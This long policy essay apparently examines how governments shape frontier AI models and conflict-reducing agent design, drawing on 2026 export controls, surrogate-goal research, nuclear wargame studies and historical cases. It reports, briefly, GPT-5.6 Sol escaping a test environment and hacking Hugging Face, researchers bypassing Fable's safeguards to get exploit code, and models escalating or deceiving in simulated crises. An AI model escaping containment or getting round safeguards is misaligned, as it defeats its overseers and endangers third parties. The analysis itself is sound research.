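President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how much longer the public may have to wait.

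The benchmark measures what a model can do, not how it tends to behave. Two models that are equally good at hacking would get the same score even if one of them retaliated against every slight in a negotiation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. That shift leaves companies in control of the training choices that matter most for AI conflict. The Service adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, so officials could learn enough to make wider demands later.

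### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and, like its predecessor, was available only to selected organizations. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

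Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department probably relied on its power to impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, which it had used before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein finds this legal basis plausible but doubts that it covers a ban on all foreign use. The rules fit a model's weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. But a customer in Paris who uses Fable never receives the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote use.

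The reason the government gave in its letter did not quite match the one it gave publicly. According to Gizmodo, the letter cited a risk of "military-intelligence end use" and did not mention cybersecurity. Officials had acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company had refused. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

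Anthropic nevertheless changed Fable, "working closely with the government" to train a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback, which is that the classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during routine coding. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

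This is the clearest case of the US government changing how a model behaves for every customer. Fable could now refuse to help an engineer in Brazil with a debugging task, even if the engineer had never dealt with the US government. But the change affected only one layer of agent design, the built-in safeguards, and only one subject, hacking. There is no public sign that Anthropic retrained Fable's general dispositions, and a filter for hacking requests would not affect how an agent responds to a blockade.

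Anthropic also promised the department that it would look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, according to the law firm Steptoe. Another firm, Spencer Fane, notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change", without giving any criteria. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but the published terms cover only security and access, not the model's values.

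### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but in late June two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", Cybersecurity Dive reports. The general release followed on 9 July.

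Officials spent those days deciding who could use GPT-5.6, and there is no public sign that they asked OpenAI to alter it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, and an unreleased prototype had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A benchmark of hacking skill might have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol was capable of this, but not whether it would try. Reviewers face the same difficulty in judging how readily an agent makes threats, because they have to put it in a dispute and watch what it does.

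### Whether the government now licenses AI models

People with quite different politics concluded that the voluntary framework was a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it in June as de facto preapproval. Adam Conner, a technology policy expert, gave the fullest argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner thinks the government's steps amount to a licence only in combination, because together they let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After the export controls on Anthropic, every other developer knew it might face similar treatment if it turned down a request.

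The government denies this. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official said the June order rules out mandatory licensing, but the order's disclaimer provides only that nothing in its own section authorizes a licensing requirement. Another section preserves whatever powers departments already have under other laws. The licence requirement that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic ten days later was therefore consistent with the order's text, although it contradicted the impression the order gave.

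Before the controls, Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. That may still be right, and the legal doubts about the June letter are serious. The Harvard Law Review notes that the administration had itself withdrawn the rule that would have put model weights on the export control list. But a power of doubtful legality can still be effective if companies cannot wait for a court to rule. A company that loses its best product overnight has a strong reason to settle, and Anthropic got its models back after 18 days.

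"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic, which could not sell its models until the department relented. It describes OpenAI's case less well, because nobody knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had launched on schedule.

The government's secrecy makes the wider system hard to judge. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government had finished the framework by early August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records in September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The administration agreed that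 month to produce key documents but then declined to, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the records it withheld. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28, dated from late June to mid-September, are messages telling AI companies which partners officials have cleared for early access. These dates suggest that the practice continued after GPT-5.6's general release. However, Protect Democracy had specifically requested records about trusted partners, not correspondence about how models behave. The list is therefore good evidence that the government controls early access, but it can't rule out private demands about models' behaviour.

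### Federal rules on what a model may say

A July 2025 order on "woke AI" comes closer to regulating a model's character. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and whose developers have not deliberately built partisan or ideological judgements into the answers. A company can meet much of the second requirement by disclosing information to agencies, such as the standing instructions it gives the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

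No public evidence shows that this order has changed any company's general model. A supplier can comply by providing documents or a separate government version, and several already make such versions for other reasons. A company might still change its general model because maintaining one version is cheaper than maintaining two. That change would be hard to trace to the order, since many private customers also want a model that avoids taking political sides.

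The order gives developers another reason to disclose how they train models to handle disputes. A hostile official might call a model's preference for talks over threats ideological, but a developer that had disclosed that preference would have a good defence under the order's terms.

The any-lawful-use clauses that the Pentagon has required since January 2026 have even less effect on the model sold to everyone. They determine what a buyer may do with its own copy, and a company can agree to them without changing the model's weights. Google's promise to adjust safety settings at the government's request goes further, but it applies only to the government's service, so a bank that buys Gemini still gets the same model as before.

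Conner worries that the two kinds of power could merge, with officials secretly requiring particular content as a condition of release. The James Madison Institute warns that whoever is in office will use a regulatory choke point as a political tool. Neither gives an example of officials doing this to a model's political content. The Fable episode makes the concern more credible because the department restricted access and Anthropic changed a safeguard within three weeks.

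### The European Union's military exclusion

The European Union has clearer legal powers over models sold to everyone than the United States does. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement. It can evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model if necessary. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover American companies that offer their models in Europe. They extend to how a model behaves, because the Commission can require a safer design as well as block an unsafe one.

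The Act does not apply to AI systems that an organization supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It makes no difference whether the organization is an army or a private contractor. The effect depends on where in the supply chain a system sits, as the strait example shows:

- A shipping company uses an AI agent to negotiate port fees. The agent and the general-purpose model inside it are both subject to the Act.
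- A European defence ministry builds a blockade negotiator on the same model. The negotiator is exempt, but the model remains subject to the Act because the developer also sells it to civilians.
- A defence contractor trains a system from scratch for armed forces alone. The Act does not cover it at all.

The exclusion therefore removes the systems most likely to threaten another state from the Commission's direct oversight, but the Commission keeps some indirect influence over them. If the Commission required a developer to correct a dangerous tendency in a general-purpose model, the correction would carry over to the military version unless the ministry removed it through further training. The Commission could also affect American military agents in this way, since the Pentagon's suppliers adapt models they also sell in Europe. However, it has no power to check whether a correction remains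 in the military version.

The Commission would also have to see the tendency as a risk. The code of practice that many developers use to comply with the Act requires them always to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, so a researcher could argue that destructive bargaining between agents is one of them. A civilian regulator should be easier to persuade of this than a defence ministry, because the regulator does not itself rely on threats.

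European officials also need access to the models. On 1 June, the Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to the first Mythos model, according to PPC Land. Less than two weeks later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from that model's successor. A US decision about release could therefore stop European regulators from examining how an American model behaves.

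### Control over release and control over behaviour

By December 2026, public evidence showed much more government control over whether companies released their models, and to whom, than over how the models behaved. Officials took two models off the market, delayed a third and approved individual customers. Their one documented effect on a general model's behaviour was a stricter filter for hacking requests.

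Anthropic made other changes to Fable in 2026 that had nothing to do with government orders. It had covertly limited the model's use for AI research, but reversed that policy within about a day of launch after researchers and developers complained (Fortune, 2026). It later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, with advice from outside experts, so that the model would refuse fewer harmless questions. Anthropic says it started with a very broad filter so that it could release Fable sooner. Customers and outside scientists could evidently still influence a frontier model's safeguards without going through a government.

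Developers have less freedom with models that the military has already adopted. In June a presidential memorandum required vendors to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying AI systems that US forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. If Anthropic or OpenAI discovered that its model escalated disputes, it could correct the public version immediately but would need permission to change the version a combatant command was using.

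Governments can also affect conflict by controlling who gets a model and when, without changing the model itself. Tech Policy Press reported that when the department first eased its block on Mythos 5, it allowed access only for organizations named in an annex to its letter and for Anthropic's foreign employees. If officials gave their own defence ministry a stronger negotiating agent months before anyone else, the ministry might become more willing to make threats. Its rival also could not test the agent, so a surrogate goal would give the ministry little protection, because such a goal works only if the rival knows about it and has some reason to think it is real.

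Developers may also start to train models with the reviewers in mind. A company that expects officials to hold back a model that is good at hacking has a reason to weaken that ability before anyone asks. The review gives it no similar reason to reduce a model's tendency toward spite or brinkmanship as long as the known tests cover only cyber capabilities. Researchers could try to get such tendencies added to the review, which would affect several companies at once. But security officials could also use the review to ask for a model that backs down less easily. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a request because they see neither the framework nor the version the company first submitted.

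## Whether conflict-reducing design would survive in military systems

Researchers' proposed designs for preventing AI conflict vary widely in how much they depend on defence ministries. A developer can train a model not to be spiteful without anyone else's agreement, but two hostile governments would have to agree before their agents could follow a shared bargaining rule.

| Design | What it does | Whose consent it needs |
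|---|---|---|
| Training against spite or needless escalation | Makes an agent less inclined to hurt an opponent at its own side's expense, or to raise the stakes without good reason | The developer's, and the ministry must not undo it |
| Surrogate goal | Draws threats towards something harmless | The developer's or the ministry's, and the rival must believe in it |
| Safe Pareto improvement | Replaces a dangerous contest with a milder one that leaves neither side worse off | Usually both governments' |
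| Mutual inspection | Lets each side check how the other's agent will behave | Both governments', and that of the companies whose models they inspect |

### How a surrogate goal works

Suppose a rival demands fishing rights worth 6 to a ministry, and threatens a blockade that would cost the ministry 10. The ministry's agent gives in half the time, and when it refuses, the rival carries out the threat. Each threat then costs the ministry 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 on average. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

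Now suppose the agent acts as if losing a worthless token, such as an empty barge, were as bad as the blockade. The rival can threaten the barge instead, and the agent still gives in half the time. When it refuses, the ministry loses only a barge it did not need, so its loss from an executed threat is 0 instead of 10, and its average loss per threat falls from 8 to 3. The rival is no worse off, because it gets the fishing rights as often as before.

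According to *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), this works only if the rival believes that the agent will respond to both threats in the same way, and if carrying out the substitute threat costs the rival as much as carrying out the original. Sinking a barge is much cheaper than running a blockade, so the rival might threaten barges more often or demand more each time. If it made twice as many threats and asked for 9 instead of 6, the ministry would lose 2 × 0.5 × 9 = 9 where it used to lose 8. The paper avoids this problem by having the rival threaten to burn exactly as much of its own money as carrying out the real threat would have cost it.

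The rival also needs a reason to switch, because if the agent treats both threats identically, the rival may as well threaten the blockade. The ministry could make its agent slightly less willing to give in to blockade threats, but then the agent would behave differently towards a rival who had never heard of the surrogate goal. The method also covers only threats that the rival would rather not carry out, so if the blockade would help the rival win a war, the rival will not switch to threatening a barge.

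### Why a ministry might accept or refuse one

A ministry could find this design attractive because it doesn't weaken the ministry's bargaining position. Adopting it requires no treaty and no estimate of how likely the rival is to make threats. The ministry can keep its agent as stubborn as before, and the blockade becomes less likely.

The objections are partly political. A minister would have to explain to parliament why the country gave up fishing rights to save an empty barge. Governments like to say that they never yield to threats, but a surrogate goal is useful only if the government's agent would sometimes yield. The ministry would also have to show a hostile state enough of the agent's design to convince it that the surrogate goal is real, and the ministry's security officials would probably resist that.

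Human approval creates a more basic difficulty, because an officer who has to confirm the agent's decision knows that the barge is worthless and has strong reason to refuse. The rival can predict this and go back to threatening the blockade. A surrogate goal therefore works best when the agent decides by itself, but many people concerned about military AI want a person to decide. Officers could promise to treat both threats alike, but the rival would have to trust them to keep that promise under pressure.

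### What the first tests found

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version, the company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and in the other it threatens to burn the same amount of money. If the surrogate goal is implemented well, the model gives in equally often in both versions. The researchers checked this by sampling each model 20 times per scenario.

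Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly. Training the model further on examples worked much better, as did using software that prompted the model to spot a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and answer the translation in a fresh conversation with no mention of surrogate goals.

The translation method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 other situations in which money might burn but no one makes a threat, to test whether a model would start protecting banknotes needlessly. The translation method changed behaviour by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for further training.

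That result affects whose consent is needed. A developer can install a surrogate goal through training before it delivers a model, but the cleaner method is implemented in the software around the model. A military customer often writes that software, so this method would need the ministry's active help.

The tests used models from 2023 and 2024 and allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. Real disputes can involve other responses and third parties. The ministry might answer a blockade by escorting merchant ships, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to sink a barge would be. A blockade would also hurt a neutral country's shipping, which sinking a barge would not. Oesterheld and colleagues list both problems as unsolved. They also did not test whether an opponent would believe that the agent had the surrogate goal.

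### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a concept Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the terms of a dispute that leaves every side at least as well off, however the dispute would otherwise have gone. The last condition makes the concept useful because a side may reject a change if it expects to do better without it. In a game of chicken, for example, two drivers might both gain by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, but neither will accept the toss if each expects the other to swerve anyway.

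*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a numerical example. Each cell shows the payoffs to the first and second player, before and after the improvement.

| | Second player dares | Second player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First player dares** | −9, −9 becomes −2, −2 | 5, 1 becomes 5, 3 |
| **First player swerves** | 1, 5 becomes 3, 5 | 3, 3 becomes 4, 4 |

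The players agree in advance to settle the dispute through a "token game". Each secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the pair of answers determines what they do in reality. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they collide with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Each player's expected payoff is then −2 instead of −9.

The other improvements rely on the second player conceding completely, which it would never do without a deal because it would get 0 and the first player would get 8. A deal lets them share the 8. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives it 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3.

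Making collisions less harmful does not give a player more reason to dare, because every payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, which halves the benefit of daring along with the danger. Compared with swerving, daring now gains 1 instead of 2 against an opponent who swerves, and loses 5 instead of 10 against one who dares. Each side should therefore play as it would have before, and nobody has to predict who would have won.

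This would be harder for two governments than for two players, because the governments would have to bind themselves before the crisis and then pay each other during it. They would also need some unused gain to share. Without the option of conceding, these two players could not create such an improvement on their own, because the outcomes in which at least one swerves already divide up everything available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that selling the risk to an outside party would make improvements possible in almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed, but it is hard to think of anyone who would insure two nuclear powers against each other.

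A ministry might also reject the bargain because it judges success by its lead over the other country, which the definition leaves out. When the first player dares and the second swerves, the first gains nothing from the new terms and the second gains 2, so the first player's lead shrinks by 2.

### Credible commitment and mutual inspection

Joint commitments are worth little unless each side can check the other's commitment. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that are computer programs and can "renegotiate".

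If two programs each contain a renegotiation step and their usual strategies would produce a wasteful outcome for both, they replace it with one that both prefer. A ministry that showed its rival such a program might also reveal which threats make its agent give in.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores commitments that the parties can verify afterwards, which would let a ministry keep its agent secret during the negotiation. This approach suits states that negotiate fishing quotas every year, because a state that cheated would lose the other side's trust in the next round. It offers much less protection in a crisis that might end in war.

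Checking a language model is harder than checking a short program. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. If two states signed an arms-control agreement but each relied on its own model for advice, neither could realistically enforce it. Inspectors might still be able to check something simpler, such as whether the model is technically able to send an ultimatum without a person's approval.

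Agents that can commit to promises can also commit to threats, so Hammond and colleagues list limits on agents' power to commit as a possible remedy, along with tools for mutual transparency. Defence ministries may want the power to commit without the transparency, which is more dangerous than having both.

### What crisis simulations show about training

Training models against spite or needless escalation requires the least cooperation. Researchers have mostly tested how existing models behave in simulated crises, which gives some idea of how much this training would need to correct.

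In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran eight-nation simulations, each covering 14 imaginary days. Each agent could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack.

GPT-3.5 more than doubled its average escalation score in the neutral scenario. GPT-4 never launched a nuclear attack, but nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions taken by a version without the usual training in safety and following instructions. That version once explained its decision by saying, "We have it! Let's use it." The training evidently made a large difference, although the version without it was also worse at following the rules of the exercise.

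In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

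(The university's own announcement, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), leads with a different result that happens to have the same value. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95% of the games.)

The game's rules partly explain these results. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose ground, whereas a real government might get something in return. The refusal to concede is still worrying, but the experiment cannot show whether the models generally avoid compromise or were responding sensibly to rules that penalised it.

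Payne's results also show why a ministry might not want a restrained agent. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually cautious, its opponents learned to exploit this, and it won no games. When the scenario had a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. The scenarios also differed in their stories, so the deadlines may not account for the whole change. But a test without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was.

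Credibility did not reliably reduce escalation either. Two copies of Claude treated each other's threats as highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and their game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also treated each other's signals as credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns. These are single games, but they suggest that credibility helps keep the peace only if the agent's commitments are peaceful.

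### A larger test with a different result

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice models give instead of having them compete. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered about 380,000 multiple-choice questions based on them. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8% to 23% of the time. They recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers.

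This does not contradict Payne's 95%. In one of Payne's games, two players had many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a reason to try to win, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation with no opponent. A ministry may get results closer to Payne's if it lets a model run a long negotiation, and closer to those of Jensen and colleagues if it uses the model to draft options.

The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would therefore learn little about what the model tended to recommend. The models also chose nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31% of the time) than when they advised the United States (10%),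 though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

Claude never recommended nuclear use, yet it turned down arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Training a model only to avoid escalation might therefore leave its approach to agreements unchanged. The fixed list of answers may exaggerate this reluctance to accept agreements, however. When the researchers let models reject the listed answers in a smaller sample, all 14 responses that did so on arms control proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

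### What the simulations cannot show

Nobody knows how much of the escalation comes from the models. League and Dawson (2026) raise this question in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, after running their own wargame between two AI-controlled nuclear powers with a border dispute. The scenario, the available actions, the scoring and the referee could all contribute. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that a language model can introduce escalation itself when it decides the consequences of each move. In the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 described the consequences in every game, whichever model was playing.

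The simulations also leave out most of a military system. The researchers tested commercial models with short prompts, while armed forces may use government-tuned models, secret data and additional software. The experiments had no officers who could ignore a bad recommendation. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he added that models already advise human strategists. The experiments are good evidence that a model's behaviour in a crisis depends heavily on the set-up, but they don't reliably show how often a deployed system would escalate.

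None of these studies compared two copies of the same model, one trained against spite and one not, before and after a ministry had adapted them. That comparison would be the most valuable experiment on conflict-reducing design.

### Whether trained dispositions last

Further training can weaken or remove what a developer taught a model earlier. Rivera and colleagues, citing other researchers' work, say it seems easy to return a safety-trained model to something like its original state. A ministry that retrains a model to refuse fewer requests might also unintentionally weaken the model's reluctance to escalate, though the size of that effect is unknown.

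A disposition can also give way without retraining, as GPT-5.2's did when Payne introduced deadlines. Even when facing defeat, though, GPT-5.2 still did not choose all-out nuclear war, and it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Two of its games ended in all-out war anyway because the simulation sometimes turned a chosen action into a more extreme one by accident. Payne suspects that training on human feedback produced this restraint but cannot prove it without access to OpenAI's records.

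A disposition also may not carry over to a company's other models. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test, asked models whether to destroy an enemy missile battery if this would save 1,000 of their own civilians and kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5. A ministry that switched to another model from the same supplier might therefore get different advice without realizing it.

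Some designs would probably last longer than others. A ministry is more likely to keep training against spite than a reluctance to make threats. Surrogate goals look the most fragile, because they require the agent to respond to two threats in nearly the same way. If the retrained agent gave in to half of blockade threats but only a third of barge threats, the rival would go back to threatening a blockade.

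### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation can help someone decide whether to work with developers or governments. The value of the work is the share of relevant agents it could reach, multiplied by the chance that the designer adopts the method and by the chance that it survives in use. The numbers below are invented to show how the choice depends on them. "Company design" means companies make the choices that matter for conflict, and "state design" means governments do.

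| | Company design | State design |
|---|---|---|
| Work with developers | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.084 | 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.009 |
| Work with governments | 0 | 0.6 × *g* × 0.9 = 0.54*g* |

The work could reach 60% of the relevant agents in every case. When companies design the systems, developers adopt the method with probability 0.2, and it survives military adaptation with probability 0.7. When states design them, both probabilities are much lower for a method that comes from developers. The chance of persuading a government, *g*, is unknown. A method that a government has chosen survives with probability 0.9, because the government has less reason to undo it.

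If the probability of state design is *s*, working with developers is worth 0.084(1 − *s*) + 0.009*s*, and working with governments is worth 0.54*gs*. Government work is better when

*s* > 0.084 / (0.075 + 0.54*g*).

With a 3% chance of persuading a government, government work would be the better choice only if state design were more than about 92% likely. With a 10% chance, the threshold falls to about 65%. Someone who thought state design was 50% likely would need a more than 17% chance of persuading a government for government work to be the better choice.

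The table undervalues work with governments because it gives that work no value under company design, although a persuaded government could regulate companies or write better contracts. If the work were worth half as much under company design as under state design, the 65% threshold would fall to about 56%. The threshold also depends on how likely a developer's training is to survive. If that chance were 0.35 instead of 0.7 under company design, and government work again had no value there, the threshold would be about 48%.

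The calculation fits training against spite better than it fits a joint commitment between two ministries. Developers could build the tools for such a commitment, but no company can sign it on a government's behalf.

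## How scientists have tried to persuade security establishments

The third premise of the return argument is that security establishments are as hard to persuade as ever. Scientists have been trying since 1945, when some who had worked on the atomic bomb asked their government not to drop it on Japan without warning. They failed, but later scientists got the United States to fit locks to its nuclear weapons, and probably helped bring about a treaty against missile defences. These few famous episodes show which requests officials accepted and how those requests reached them, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a government is to be persuaded, because historians tend to write about unusual cases.

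### The Chicago scientists in 1945

By the spring of 1945, the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had mostly finished its Manhattan Project work of proving that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and finding a way to make plutonium. Its scientists therefore had more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out, and the army needed them less.

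In June 1945 a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes et al., 1945) argued that using the atomic bomb in a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make international control of atomic energy harder to achieve. It suggested demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a panel of senior physicists linked the scientists to the policymakers by advising Stimson's committee on the bomb. One of them, Arthur Compton, took the Franck Report to Stimson's office with a covering note pointing out that it ignored the lives the bomb might save. It is unclear whether Stimson read the report. Within days, the panel advised that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

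Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly with a petition. Seventy project scientists signed it in July, according to Gnomon Chronicles' *Franck Report*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it.

Historians have little doubt that the scientists failed to persuade anyone with power over the bomb. Franck's committee conceded that it did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy. The senior panel made much the same concession but still recommended using the bomb. Knowing how to build the bomb gave neither group the right to decide what to do with it, so Stimson could follow the scientists who agreed with the existing plan.

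The scientists were more successful after the war, when they could speak in public. In 1946 they lobbied Congress against leaving atomic energy under heavy military influence, and Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, overseen by a joint committee of both houses. International control of atomic energy was never established. Vaynman (2005) thought that the scientists' plea for a "long-range national policy" on nuclear weapons was still unanswered.

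### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

By 1949 some scientists had the access that Szilard had lacked. After the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer chaired, whether it was doing enough for the country's defence. The committee met for two days in October and heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. All eight members present hoped that the United States could avoid developing a hydrogen bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet response, while the other six, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise. *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949) gives the six members' view that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh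 any military advantage".

The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) told Truman that it could not make the final decision on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Truman also received advice from the Joint Chiefs, members of Congress and physicists who wanted the bomb, such as Edward Teller. In January 1950 he ordered the work to go ahead.

Part of the General Advisory Committee's case against the hydrogen bomb was technical, because nobody yet knew how to make one work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way in 1951, which removed that objection. Oppenheimer later called the new design "technically sweet". Anthropic's technical argument against autonomous weapons could also stop applying if the technology improves.

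The advice also did Oppenheimer lasting harm. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, the government's lawyer questioned him about the 1949 report. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which he admits signing a statement that a super bomb "should never be produced". The Commission revoked his clearance. An engineer in a secret AI project who objected to a coercive agent might reasonably fear the same treatment.

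In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975), the weapons physicist Herbert York judged that the committee had been basically right. It is less certain that its advice would have prevented an arms race, because the two countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time. The committee had formal access and was nearly united, but it could not stop a weapon that the president thought a rival might get first.

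### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Its history is the best evidence that technical experts can change a weapon's design over the objections of senior officers.

Several people have claimed the idea of the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* names Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s, along with the weapons laboratories and the congressional joint committee. When scientists from the Livermore laboratory showed military officers a prototype in 1960, the officers thought their existing precautions were good enough.

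Congress was easier to convince. Late that year, members of the joint committee toured NATO bases with two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster. At a secret session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled finding that American custody of the weapons was only a token and that in practice allied forces had them. The members worried about sabotage, or a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable country. Agnew suggested an electronic lock whose master control would stay in American hands. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission was also on the trip, and the laboratories soon began work.

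The Joint Chiefs still saw no problem. OpEd News' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of notes on declassified documents, reports that a State Department lawyer who read their 1961 paper on the subject was most disturbed by the impression that units in the field would fire their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

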